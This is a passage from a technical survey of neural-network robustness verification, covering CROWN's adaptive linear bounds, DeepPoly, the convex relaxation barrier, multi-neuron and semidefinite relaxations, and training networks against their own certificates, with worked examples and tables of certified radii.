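This is linear in s, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The rule is therefore

- s = 1 if u ≥ |l|
- s = 0 if u < |l|.

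Zhang and colleagues call this selection adaptive because it depends on each neuron's bounds. In the running example, h1 has bounds [−1, 3], so its lower line gets slope 1. The area between the ReLU graph and this line is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for Fast-Lin's slope of 3/4. For h2, with bounds [−2, 2], every slope from 0 to 1 gives an area of 2, and the rule sets the slope to 1.

The two margins from the running example now come out as follows.

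| | Margin A | Margin B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients on h1, h2, h3 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Lines used at h1, h2 | lower, none | lower, upper |
| Coefficients on z1, z2, z3 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, −0.5, 0 |
| Coefficients on x1, x2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Constants | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Input box | 0 | −2 |
| CROWN's bound | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fast-Lin's bound | −0.25 | 0.05 |

CROWN finds the exact minimum of margin A, which Fast-Lin could not certify, but fails to certify margin B, which Fast-Lin did. Both results come from raising the slope at h1 from 3/4 to 1, which adds x1 + x2 to the margin with full weight. In margin A, this cancels the x1 + x2 that h3 subtracts, so the input no longer affects the bound. In margin B, nothing cancels it, so the coefficients on the inputs grow. The constant rises by 0.25, but minimizing over the input box now subtracts 2 instead of 1.5.

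CROWN does better at smaller radii. It can certify both margins up to a radius of 0.93, where margin B fails first, while Fast-Lin can certify both only up to about 0.81, where margin A fails first.

A tighter bound on a hidden neuron can also tighten the bounds in every later layer. Suppose margin A were the input of another ReLU. For the lower bound, CROWN uses the line z1 for h1, and both input coefficients are 0. For the upper bound, it uses 0.75z1 + 0.75, and both are −0.25. The resulting bounds of 0.5 and 1.5 are exact, and since both are positive, the new neuron would always be on. Fast-Lin's bounds are −0.25 and 1.5, so the neuron would remain unstable and its upper line would overestimate its output by up to 0.21.

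### The lower slope is Wong and Kolter's alpha

The earlier argument matching Fast-Lin's lines to dual variables works for any lower slope s between 0 and 1, so CROWN's lower slope is Wong and Kolter's α. The two backward passes also match at an unstable neuron, where CROWN multiplies a positive coefficient by s and the dual network multiplies a negative ν̂ by α. These are the same step because ν̂ is minus CROWN's coefficient in every layer.

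For a ReLU network with given pre-activation bounds, CROWN's lower bound is Wong and Kolter's dual objective J, evaluated at a different α.

The dual network also explains why CROWN needs two sets of coefficients. Running the dual network with −c in place of c gives an upper bound on a neuron. When α is u/(u − l), the backward pass is linear, so this second run only reverses the signs of the first run's coefficients. With any other α, the pass treats positive and negative values differently, so the second run gives new coefficients.

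CROWN's adaptive rule is therefore another way of picking a feasible dual point. Weak duality makes it sound, and for the same l and u it cannot beat the LP optimum. Nothing guarantees that it beats Wong and Kolter's fixed choice. For margin B, the bound as a function of the slope at h1 is 0.3 − |α − 1/2|:

| Slope at h1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on margin B | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

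The adaptive rule can only choose 0 or 1, and here these are the two worst slopes available. This is partly because, with one hidden layer, the bound is concave in the slopes, and a concave function always has its minimum at a corner of the allowed range. The adaptive rule always picks a corner, which is the best point on margin A but the worst on margin B.

The area measure does not distinguish these cases, because it is computed for one neuron at a time and weights every z between l and u equally. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. But any slope gives a valid bound, so a verifier can try several and keep the best result for each margin. In the example, one pass with CROWN's slopes and one with Fast-Lin's would certify both margins. Later verifiers search for good slopes by gradient ascent.

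### Tangents and chords for smooth activations

The backward pass needs only one line that bounds the activation function from above and one that bounds it from below, so the function doesn't have to be a ReLU. Zhang and colleagues derive such lines for the sigmoid, tanh and arctan. All three functions are S-shaped, curving upwards (convex) for negative z and downwards (concave) for positive z. The lines are either tangents, which touch the curve at one point, or chords, which join two points on it.

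- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on the whole range. The chord between its endpoints lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex, so the chord is the upper line and any tangent is a lower line.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line ends at the right endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≤ 0.

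In the third case, d has no simple formula, so CROWN finds it by binary search. If the tangent from the left endpoint touches the curve only beyond u, the chord lies above the curve and serves as the upper line. The chord also serves as the lower line when the tangent for that line touches the curve below l.

For a sigmoid with pre-activation bounds of −2 and 2, the tangent from the left endpoint touches the curve at about 0.92. The two lines are approximately

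0.204z + 0.473 ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.204z + 0.527.

They are only about 0.05 apart, whereas interval arithmetic would allow anything from 0.12 to 0.88.

Dvijotham and colleagues had already bounded networks with such activation functions by searching over multipliers. CROWN replaces that search with a fixed pair of lines for each neuron. This is faster but can be looser, because the lines do not adapt to the margin. Zhang and colleagues say that the common activation functions leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus fit the framework just as easily.

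CROWN also has a quadratic variant, which replaces a line with a parabola. For an unstable ReLU, the parabola z(z − l)/(u − l) lies below the graph and meets it at l, 0 and u. With this curve at h1, the bound on margin B in the running example is 0.24, close to the LP optimum of 0.3, while the bound on margin A is −0.06. To keep the final minimisation convex, Zhang and colleagues use curves only as lower bounds and keep straight lines as upper bounds. With this restriction, the variant cannot beat the LP optimum, since the region above such a curve contains the triangle. The minimum no longer has a closed form, so they compute it by projected gradient descent, which usually converged within a few iterations. A run that stops early gives a value above the minimum, which is not a valid bound. In networks with more than two layers, the method uses curves only for the last layer of activations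 and interval bounds for the layer before it. Zhang and colleagues tested the variant only on small two-layer networks, where they report that it gave some of the largest certified radii.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues used the ReLU networks that Weng and colleagues had trained for Fast-Lin, with the same 100 test images and randomly chosen target classes, so the radii are directly comparable. They wrote CROWN in Python with numpy and ran it on one thread of a 2.0 GHz processor. The table gives the average certified radius and the time per image for two of the larger networks.

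| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Increase | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4×[1024] | ℓ1 | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% | 1.80 s | 3.54 s |
| | ℓ2 | 0.1889 | 0.2281 | 21% | 1.78 s | 3.79 s |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | ℓ1 | 0.8647 | 1.0907 | 26% | 13.21 s | 22.43 s |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 12.57 s | 21.82 s |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 8.98 s | 16.66 s |

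Computation time increased by less than a factor of two on the CIFAR network, but by up to a factor of 2.3 on the MNIST network for ℓ∞ perturbations, which exceeds the limit of two stated in the paper's text. One would expect computing two sets of coefficients instead of one to take about twice as long.

CROWN's advantage over Fast-Lin grows with depth. For ℓ∞ perturbations of MNIST images, its radius was about 9% larger on the two-layer network, 16% on the three-layer network and 21% on the four-layer network, all with 1,024 neurons per layer. The largest increase in the paper was 28%, on a six-layer CIFAR network. Tighter bounds in early layers tighten the relaxation in all later layers, so small gains can accumulate.

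This probably also explains how CROWN could certify a larger radius than a linear program. On the three-layer MNIST network, CROWN's ℓ∞ radius was 0.0258, while an LP solver had certified only 0.0243 on the same network in Weng and colleagues' experiments. The solver minimised the margin over the full triangles, but those triangles came from Fast-Lin's pre-activation bounds. CROWN uses a weaker relaxation for the margin but recomputes the bounds for the hidden neurons with better lines. It took 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 53 for the LP solver. The timings may come from different machines, but hardware is unlikely to explain a factor of nearly 40.

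Even so, CROWN only slightly narrows the gap between certified radii and the distances at which known attacks succeed. On the four-layer MNIST network, the average ℓ∞ attack distance was 13 times CROWN's radius and 16 times Fast-Lin's.

The largest network had six layers of 2,048 neurons, or more than 10,000 neurons, and CROWN took 47 to 73 seconds per image on it. Versions with tanh and arctan activations took roughly 20% longer. Their certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.00055, about half the 0.00114 for ReLU. The smaller radius may be due to looser linear bounds rather than less robust networks, but the paper reports no attack distances for these versions that could show whether this is the case.

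The corresponding comparison on MNIST is harder to use because the main text lists certain tanh, sigmoid and arctan results under a three-layer network, while the appendix lists the same figures under a four-layer one. The running times suggest that the main text is right. If so, the three-layer network's ℓ∞ radius was 0.0212 with sigmoid and 0.0118 with tanh, compared with 0.0258 with ReLU.

### Where CROWN came from

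The CROWN paper presents Fast-Lin as the special case in which both slopes are equal, and uses it as the main baseline. Four of CROWN's five authors (Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Luca Daniel) had also worked on Fast-Lin, and Zhang and Weng share first authorship on both papers.

CROWN is mathematically linked to Wong and Kolter's dual network, but the paper does not describe it as a development of their work. The paper cites them for relaxing exact verification to a linear program and bases its own LP baseline on that program. It also lists their method as one that scales to deep networks but handles only ReLU. It does not mention that the lower slope is their variable α, although Weng and colleagues had already pointed out that Fast-Lin and the dual network compute the same bounds.

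Zhang and colleagues discuss Dvijotham and colleagues' Lagrangian method more briefly. They note that it can also handle general activation functions but "trades off the quality of robustness bound with scalability". They do not test it or include it in their table of methods, where only CROWN meets all four criteria: non-trivial bounds, support for several layers, scalability, and activation functions beyond ReLU. The remark is fair if it means the Lagrangian bound is loose when the search stops early. But for ReLU networks, the search can approach the LP optimum, which CROWN cannot exceed with the same pre-activation bounds.

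### DeepPoly, the same bound from program analysis

In January 2019, a group at ETH Zurich published DeepPoly, a verifier that computes almost the same bound as CROWN for ReLU networks. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) derives the bound through abstract interpretation, a technique for proving facts about computer programs. Abstract interpretation runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs instead of on a single input. Each operation updates the description so that it still covers every value the program could produce.

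DeepPoly treats a network as a program with two variables per neuron, one for the pre-activation and one for the output. Each variable has a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier variables, as well as numerical lower and upper bounds. DeepPoly computes the numerical bounds with the same backward pass as CROWN, substituting the linear bounds into each other until only the inputs remain and choosing between lower and upper by the sign of each coefficient.

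Singh and colleagues explain why they keep only one lower line when the triangle has two lower sides. Keeping both would give two ways to substitute for each neuron with a positive coefficient. An expression with p such neurons would then turn into 2ᵖ different lower bounds, and the number would keep growing from layer to layer. They choose the lower line by area, just as Zhang and colleagues do, comparing

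u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 with |l|(u − l)/2 for slope 1.

The rules differ only in a tie, where DeepPoly uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. In the running example, this affects h2. The lower bound on margin B uses h2's upper line, so it is −0.2 under either rule. The upper bound uses h2's lower line, so it is 4.8 with DeepPoly's slope, which is exact, and 5.3 with CROWN's.

Neither paper cites the other, so the two groups seem to have found the rule independently. But they shared a starting point, since Singh and colleagues knew Fast-Lin and compared DeepPoly with it.

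The methods differ more on S-shaped activation functions. When l is negative and u is positive, DeepPoly draws its lower line through the left endpoint and its upper line through the right one. Both lines have the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. No search for a tangent is necessary, but the lines can be much further apart. For a sigmoid between −2 and 2, they are

0.105z + 0.329 and 0.105z + 0.671,

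with a gap of 0.34, about six times CROWN's. DeepPoly's lines are not looser everywhere. At z = 2 its upper line meets the curve at 0.88, while CROWN's is at 0.94.

DeepPoly is also sound under floating-point arithmetic, in which computers round nearly every result. Zhang and colleagues describe no protection against rounding, so a margin that CROWN bounds just above zero could in principle be negative. DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If the interval contains zero, the coefficient's sign is uncertain and DeepPoly cannot apply the sign rule. It then stops substituting at that neuron and uses the neuron's numerical bounds instead.

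Singh and colleagues' experiments provide a second test of the adaptive rule. They mainly compared DeepPoly with DeepZ, the same group's earlier verifier, which was based on a different form of abstract interpretation (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*). DeepZ uses Fast-Lin's parallel lines, and Singh and colleagues state that it is as precise as Fast-Lin on feedforward ReLU networks. On networks without robust training, the adaptive slopes were clearly better. For an MNIST network with 4,106 hidden neurons and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly verified 79% of the correctly classified test images and DeepZ 58%. On a deeper network with 1,810 hidden neurons, the figures were 69% and 46%.

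The results were closer on large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, which trains networks to be provably robust. The table shows the share of correctly classified test images that each verifier certified and its average time per image.

| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
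| | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| CIFAR, 62,464 neurons | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepZ was slightly ahead of DeepPoly at ε = 0.2 on MNIST, and also at radii up to 0.1 on a smaller network trained with DiffAI. At 0.12 on the smaller network, however, DeepZ verified only 53% of the images and DeepPoly 70%. So something like the failure on margin B also happens in trained networks. One likely reason is that DiffAI trains networks against the same type of relaxation as DeepZ's, which would favour parallel lines just as Wong and Kolter's training favours their own bound.

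DeepPoly was slower than DeepZ on the convolutional networks, where DeepZ makes better use of the many zero weights. On fully connected networks, DeepPoly was usually faster, by a factor of up to seven.

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly on rotated images, a set of inputs that is not a ball. They took an image of a handwritten 3 and allowed an attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.001 and then rotate the image by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box containing all these images was too large for a proof, so they divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree and used interval arithmetic on the rotation procedure to find a box of possible images for each range. DeepPoly verified all 220 boxes in about eight minutes.

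## The common framework and its limit, from 2019

In February 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that the fast verifiers of the previous two years all work on the same relaxed problem, and that most of them solve it only approximately. The exact solution to that problem therefore limits how much robustness any of these methods can prove. The group then used a large computing cluster to measure how far this limit falls below the network's true robustness. Two of the five authors, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, had helped develop Fast-Lin and CROWN.

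### One relaxed problem

The framework keeps the layer equations and replaces each activation equation h = σ(z) with two inequalities,

f(z) ≤ h ≤ g(z) for every z between l and u,

where f is convex and g is concave. Minimising the margin is then a convex problem, whatever the activation function. The tightest f is the largest convex function that never exceeds σ, and the tightest g is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. For an unstable ReLU these are max(0, z) and the sloping line, so the optimal relaxation is the triangle. For tanh, the boundary of the region consists of two straight segments and parts of the curve itself.

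Weak duality guarantees only that the dual of this problem cannot exceed its minimum. Salman and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that the best dual value equals the minimum if f and g have finite Lipschitz constants between l and u, meaning their steepness is limited. This was already standard for linear programs, so the theorem matters mainly for other activation functions.

The usual proof of such a result relies on Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. Some networks have no such point. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z is always −1, but a loose method gives it the bounds [−1, 1]. The triangle's upper and lower bounds on h meet at z = −1, so h cannot satisfy both strictly. Salman and colleagues avoid the condition by showing that a small change in the constraints can lower the minimum by at most a proportional amount.

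Theorem 4.2 shows that the best value of Dvijotham and colleagues' dual equals that of the dual of the optimal relaxation, even though their dual starts from the exact, non-convex equations. Dvijotham and colleagues had proved this for ReLU networks, and the new theorem extends it to any "non-interactive" layer, in which no two outputs depend on the same input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers qualify, as does max-pooling over windows that do not overlap.

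As with the triangle, the reason is that a linear expression has the same minimum over a graph as over the smallest convex region containing that graph.

The relaxed problem, its dual and the dual of the non-convex problem therefore have the same optimal value. Salman and colleagues call this value the convex relaxation barrier. For a ReLU network, it is the LP optimum.

### Greedy solutions

Most of the fast methods stop short of the barrier because they are greedy. They make a choice at each neuron that looks good locally and never revise it. In the primal version, a method picks one line above and one line below each activation function and substitutes them backwards. In the dual version, it sets the multipliers from the output backwards by the rule

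ν = (upper slope)·max(0, ν̂) + (lower slope)·min(0, ν̂).

For the given lines, this ν is the best choice for the neuron's own term in the dual, but the rule doesn't account for how ν affects earlier layers. The two versions produce the same bound.

In the framework, IBP is a backward pass that stops after one layer. It treats the numerical bounds of that layer as an independent box of inputs.

| Method | What replaces an unstable ReLU | What it optimises | Bound on margin B |
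|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | The interval [0, u] | Nothing | −0.2 |
| Wong and Kolter | The triangle, in dual form | Nothing (α is fixed at u/(u − l)) | 0.05 |
| Fast-Lin | Two parallel lines | Nothing | 0.05 |
| CROWN | The upper side of the triangle and a lower line of slope 0 or 1 | The area at each neuron separately | −0.2 |
| DeepPoly | The same lines, except in ties | The area at each neuron separately | −0.2 |
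| Dvijotham et al. | Nothing at first, but the dual has the same effect as the triangle | All the multipliers jointly | Up to 0.3 |
| LP solver | The triangle | The whole relaxed problem | 0.3 |

For margin B, Wong and Kolter's bound is 0.05, and the true minimum is 0.8. Optimising would raise the bound to 0.3, the LP optimum. The rest of the gap comes from the relaxation itself, so no choice of slopes or multipliers can close it.

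### Solving every linear program

If the first kind of loss dominated in real networks, better optimisation would be enough to make verification tight. To test this, Salman and colleagues computed the LP optimum with the tightest pre-activation bounds available within the framework. They had to solve around 100 million linear programs, for every hidden neuron as well as for the margins, which took the 22 CPU-years mentioned earlier.

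They compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1, a PGD attack and Tjeng and colleagues' exact mixed-integer verifier, which they limited to an hour per problem. The table shows error rates on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It gives a range where the exact verifier ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | PGD error | Exact error | LP optimum | Wong and Kolter's bound |
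|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Robust loss | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Robust loss | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, solving the linear programs exactly lowers the certified error by 8.7 percentage points, but the relaxation still leaves at least 12.9 points of excess. In the last row, by contrast, the LP optimum is within a third of a point of the exact error, so nearly all the looseness comes from not solving the linear programs exactly. But this network misclassifies 39% of clean images, so a tight certificate for it has little practical value.

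Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii on larger networks, including convolutional networks and fully connected ones with nine hidden layers, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a small convolutional MNIST network with standard training, the average radius rose from 0.0150 with Wong and Kolter's bound to 0.0189 with the LPs, while the attack succeeded at 0.0527. On a network with four convolutional layers, the corresponding figures were 0.0061, 0.0088 and 0.0433. The LPs therefore gave a substantial increase of 43% on the second network, but the attack radius was still almost five times the certified one.

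The gap was smaller for networks trained on the robust loss. The small convolutional network trained this way had an LP radius of 0.161 and an attack distance of 0.227. Wong and Kolter's radius was 0.153, only 5% below the LP radius, and the search for the LP radius had a tolerance of about 5%.

The exact error rates are better evidence that the relaxation causes the gap than the attack distances are. They come from small networks, but they show that a large part of the gap can remain even when the LP is solved exactly.

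### What the barrier covers

CROWN certified a larger radius than an LP solver that used Fast-Lin's pre-activation bounds. This did not break the limit, because the limit depends on the pre-activation bounds. No method within the framework can beat the full procedure, which also solves linear programs for the hidden neurons. Bounds from outside the framework can lower the error further.

The limit also applies only to relaxations that treat each activation as a function of its own pre-activation. Raghunathan and colleagues' gradient bound works differently, so it could beat the LP optimum on margin B. The framework also excludes exact verifiers, methods that use the relaxation inside a branching search, and methods that add cutting planes connecting several neurons.

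Nor does the barrier prevent anyone from training a network on which a loose relaxation happens to be accurate, as Salman and colleagues acknowledge.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle describes how h depends on z, but z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) relax the weighted sum and the activation together. For a single neuron whose inputs lie in a box, they find the smallest convex region containing every possible input paired with the output it produces. This still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it can be much tighter than the triangle.

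In the running example, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The triangle's upper side is

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' Theorem 1 replaces it with two inequalities:

- h2 ≤ x1 + 1
- h2 ≤ 1 − x2

Since x1 and x2 are both at least −1, x1 + 1 is at least 0 and at least x1 − x2. The triangle's line is the average of the two new lines, so requiring both new bounds is a stronger condition.

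The lower bounds on h are the same as the triangle's, but a neuron with d inputs can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ times "d choose ⌈d/2⌉" upper bounds, which is about 5 × 10³⁰ for 100 inputs. A verifier does not have to list them, because an algorithm can find the most strongly violated inequality for particular values of the inputs and the output in time proportional to d.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this algorithm. OptC2V solves the triangle LP, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V needs no LP solver:

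1. Run a backward pass with DeepPoly's lines and record the input that minimises the bound.
2. Run a forward pass from that input, giving each hidden neuron the value on the line that the backward pass used.
3. Wherever such a value violates one of the new inequalities, use that inequality as the neuron's upper bound.
4. Repeat the backward pass.

On margin B, the first pass gives 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1.8, whose minimum is −0.2 at (−1, −1). The relaxed h2 at that input is 1, but h2 ≤ x1 + 1 allows only 0. With this inequality in place of the old line, the next pass gives

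h1 − h2 + 1.8 ≥ (x1 + x2 + 1) − (x1 + 1) + 1.8 = x2 + 1.8,

which is at least 0.8. A single update has moved the bound from −0.2, the same as IBP, to the exact minimum.

The gain is smaller on trained networks, but still clear. The table gives the number of images each method verified out of the first 1,000 test images, with the average time per image in brackets. The fully connected networks are 6×100 and 9×200, where the second number is the width of each layer. The last row is the number of correctly classified images on which an attack failed, and no sound verifier could verify more than that.

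| Method | MNIST 6×100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST 9×200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST large convolutional, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 small convolutional, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle LP | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
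| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks in the experiment, and on the 9×200 network it was about 50 times faster. One well-chosen upper line can therefore verify more than an exact solution over the triangles. OptC2V did even better, but on the 6×100 network it verified only about half of the images that survived the attack. The new region is the tightest possible only if the neuron's inputs can vary independently within their box, which they can't do in deeper layers because they all depend on the same image.

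kPoly, a verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons jointly, had similar results. It verified 441 images on the 6×100 network and 506 on the 9×200 one, according to its developers' own experiments.

### Semidefinite duals and SDP-CROWN

Semidefinite relaxations represent products of pairs of neuron values, so they can record how neurons vary together. They require a matrix with n² entries for n neurons, and solution times grow roughly as n³. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues reduced the memory and time needed with a first-order method for the dual, which improves the dual variables using gradients instead of a general semidefinite solver. Like Dvijotham and colleagues' search, it can stop early and still give a valid bound. But according to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), semidefinite verifiers remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with such solvers and hardware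 acceleration.

Chiu and colleagues instead use semidefinite programming once, on paper, to derive a formula that they insert into CROWN's backward pass. The method is for ℓ2 perturbations, where CROWN has a weakness that it does not have for ℓ∞. CROWN finds each neuron's range separately and draws its lines over those ranges, which amounts to replacing a ball with the box around it. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

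Consider the vector z of values entering a layer of ReLUs, and suppose it lies within distance ρ of a centre z⁰. For any vectors c and g and any positive number λ, Chiu and colleagues prove that

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖z⁰‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where the norms are ℓ2 norms and φ has the entries

φⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ − λz⁰ⱼ, gⱼ + λz⁰ⱼ, 0).

CROWN supplies the slopes g, and the formula replaces CROWN's constant term. The only new parameter is λ, one number per layer, which a verifier can tune by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

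For example, the sum of 100 ReLUs whose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero is at most 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each neuron's range is [−1, 1], so its upper line is (zⱼ + 1)/2. The 100 lines add up to half the sum of the inputs plus 50, which is at most 5 + 50 = 55. Solving the convex problem over the triangles exactly would also give 55. In the new formula, every c is −1 and every g is −1/2, so every entry of φ is −1/2 and its norm is 5. With λ = 5, the constant falls from 50 to 5, and the bound becomes 10, which is exact. The constant shrinks by a factor of √100, the largest improvement that Chiu and colleagues' theory allows for a ball centred at zero.

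Their main illustration is a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The verifier α-CROWN, which optimises CROWN's slopes, certified only 2.5% of the images against ℓ2 perturbations. Adding branching or cutting planes raised this to at most 6.0%, but took up to 289 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% and took 73 seconds per image.

Simply multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5% in almost no time. So the other verifiers' weak results are due more to how they handle ℓ2 balls than to the difficulty of this network. Weng and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem with Fast-Lin.

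### Which functions a convex relaxation can bound exactly

The experiments do not show whether the bounds are loose because of the relaxation or because of the way a particular network computes its function. Two networks that compute the same function can have different relaxations, so rewriting a network might make its bounds exact.

Baader, Mueller and colleagues studied this in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). For functions of one variable, rewriting can help a great deal. Every convex function made of finitely many straight pieces has a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. IBP achieves this for monotone functions, which only rise or only fall. With two variables, even a function as simple as the maximum of x1 and x2 has no finite ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly.

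The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the maximum of x1 and x2. With both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' relaxation includes the inequality h ≤ 1 − x2 for this neuron's output h, which gives the exact bound of 1. The impossibility result therefore applies to relaxations that use only a neuron's pre-activation, and a relaxation of one neuron together with its inputs can avoid that limit.

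Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether relaxing many neurons jointly removes the barrier altogether. They proved that it does not, even for a relaxation that finds the smallest convex region around each whole layer. Their example has two hidden neurons whose outputs u1 and u2 can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The later layers compute

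|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|,

whose true minimum is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

Relaxing several layers at once does not solve the problem either. Whatever fixed fraction of the layers is relaxed together, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can separate the two halves of the example by inserting enough layers that copy their inputs. They call the result a "universal convex barrier" and have formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Like the earlier hardness theorems, the result concerns specially constructed networks, so it does not show how loose a joint relaxation is on a trained classifier.

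Rewriting the network helps the whole-layer relaxation more than it helps the triangle. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that the whole-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, which must be known in advance, so it is no use as an algorithm. Splitting the inputs into suitable pieces also makes the bounds exact. In one constructed example, the whole-layer relaxation needs exponentially fewer pieces than DeepPoly.

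## Training networks against their own certificates, 2018 to 2026

The convex relaxation barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a trained network, but during training one can look for weights that keep the relaxation nearly tight. Wong and Kolter did this with their robust loss, but training a small MNIST network took them five hours. Over the next few years, several groups looked for bounds that were faster to compute. They were surprised to find that IBP, the loosest bound and the fastest to compute, often produced the networks with the best certificates.

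### How training tightens a bound

The weights affect the robust loss directly, through the matrix products, and indirectly, through the pre-activation bounds that set the slopes. The running example shows both at work. Suppose the bias of h1 is an adjustable number b instead of 1. For b between −2 and 2, the pre-activation bounds of h1 are [b − 2, b + 2], so the slope u/(u − l) is (b + 2)/4. The dual network's bound on margin A becomes

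(b + 2)²/4 − 2.5,

while the true minimum is b − 0.5. At b = 1 these are −0.25 and 0.5, as before. The gradient of the bound there is 1.5. Half of it comes from b itself and half from the effect of b on the slope.

Gradient steps therefore increase b. At b = 2 the neuron becomes stable, and both the bound and the true minimum are 1.5. The true minimum has grown by 1 and the bound by 1.75, so 0.75 of the bound's increase comes from a tighter relaxation.

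### Random projections and residual networks

Wong and Kolter's pre-activation bounds contain ℓ1 norms that take a lot of computation to evaluate exactly, because each input dimension requires its own pass through the dual network. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong et al., 2018) estimates the norms from random samples instead.

"Scaling provable adversarial defenses" (2018) estimates ℓ1 norms with random vectors drawn from the Cauchy distribution. If R is a vector of independent standard Cauchy numbers, then ν·R is also Cauchy, and the median of its absolute value is exactly ‖ν‖₁. For margin B, the input coefficients are 0.25 and 1.25, so half of all samples of 0.25R₁ + 1.25R₂ have an absolute value above 1.5, the ℓ1 norm. The method passes a fixed number of random vectors, usually 50, through the dual network and takes the median absolute value of the results. It handles the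 unstable neurons' terms the same way, because max(0, ν) = (ν + |ν|)/2. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the size of the network instead of quadratically.

An estimate can be too high or too low, so it cannot be used to certify a network. This is acceptable during training, and at test time Wong and colleagues compute the exact bound, which needs less memory when there are no gradients to store. On a small MNIST network with ε = 0.1, training with estimates from 50 projections gave a certified error of 4.99%, only slightly worse than the 4.48% from training on exact bounds.

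Their paper also extends the dual network beyond plain feedforward networks. Each operation gets its own "dual layer", and software can assemble these layers automatically. In a residual network, where some connections skip over layers, the dual network has the same skip connections running backwards.

With these changes, Wong and colleagues trained a residual network with 107,496 hidden units on CIFAR-10, taking about 28 minutes per epoch. Its certified error was 46.11% at ε = 2/255, where each colour value may change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. At ε = 8/255, the certified error was 78.22% and the clean error was 71.33%. More capacity did not reliably help at this radius, where a large convolutional network did worse than a small one.

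Wong and colleagues found that many filters in their trained networks became identically zero, leaving much of the capacity unused. They attribute this to the robust loss. With one hidden layer, the bound contains the term ε‖ν̂⁽¹⁾‖₁, which penalises large weights much as a regulariser does.

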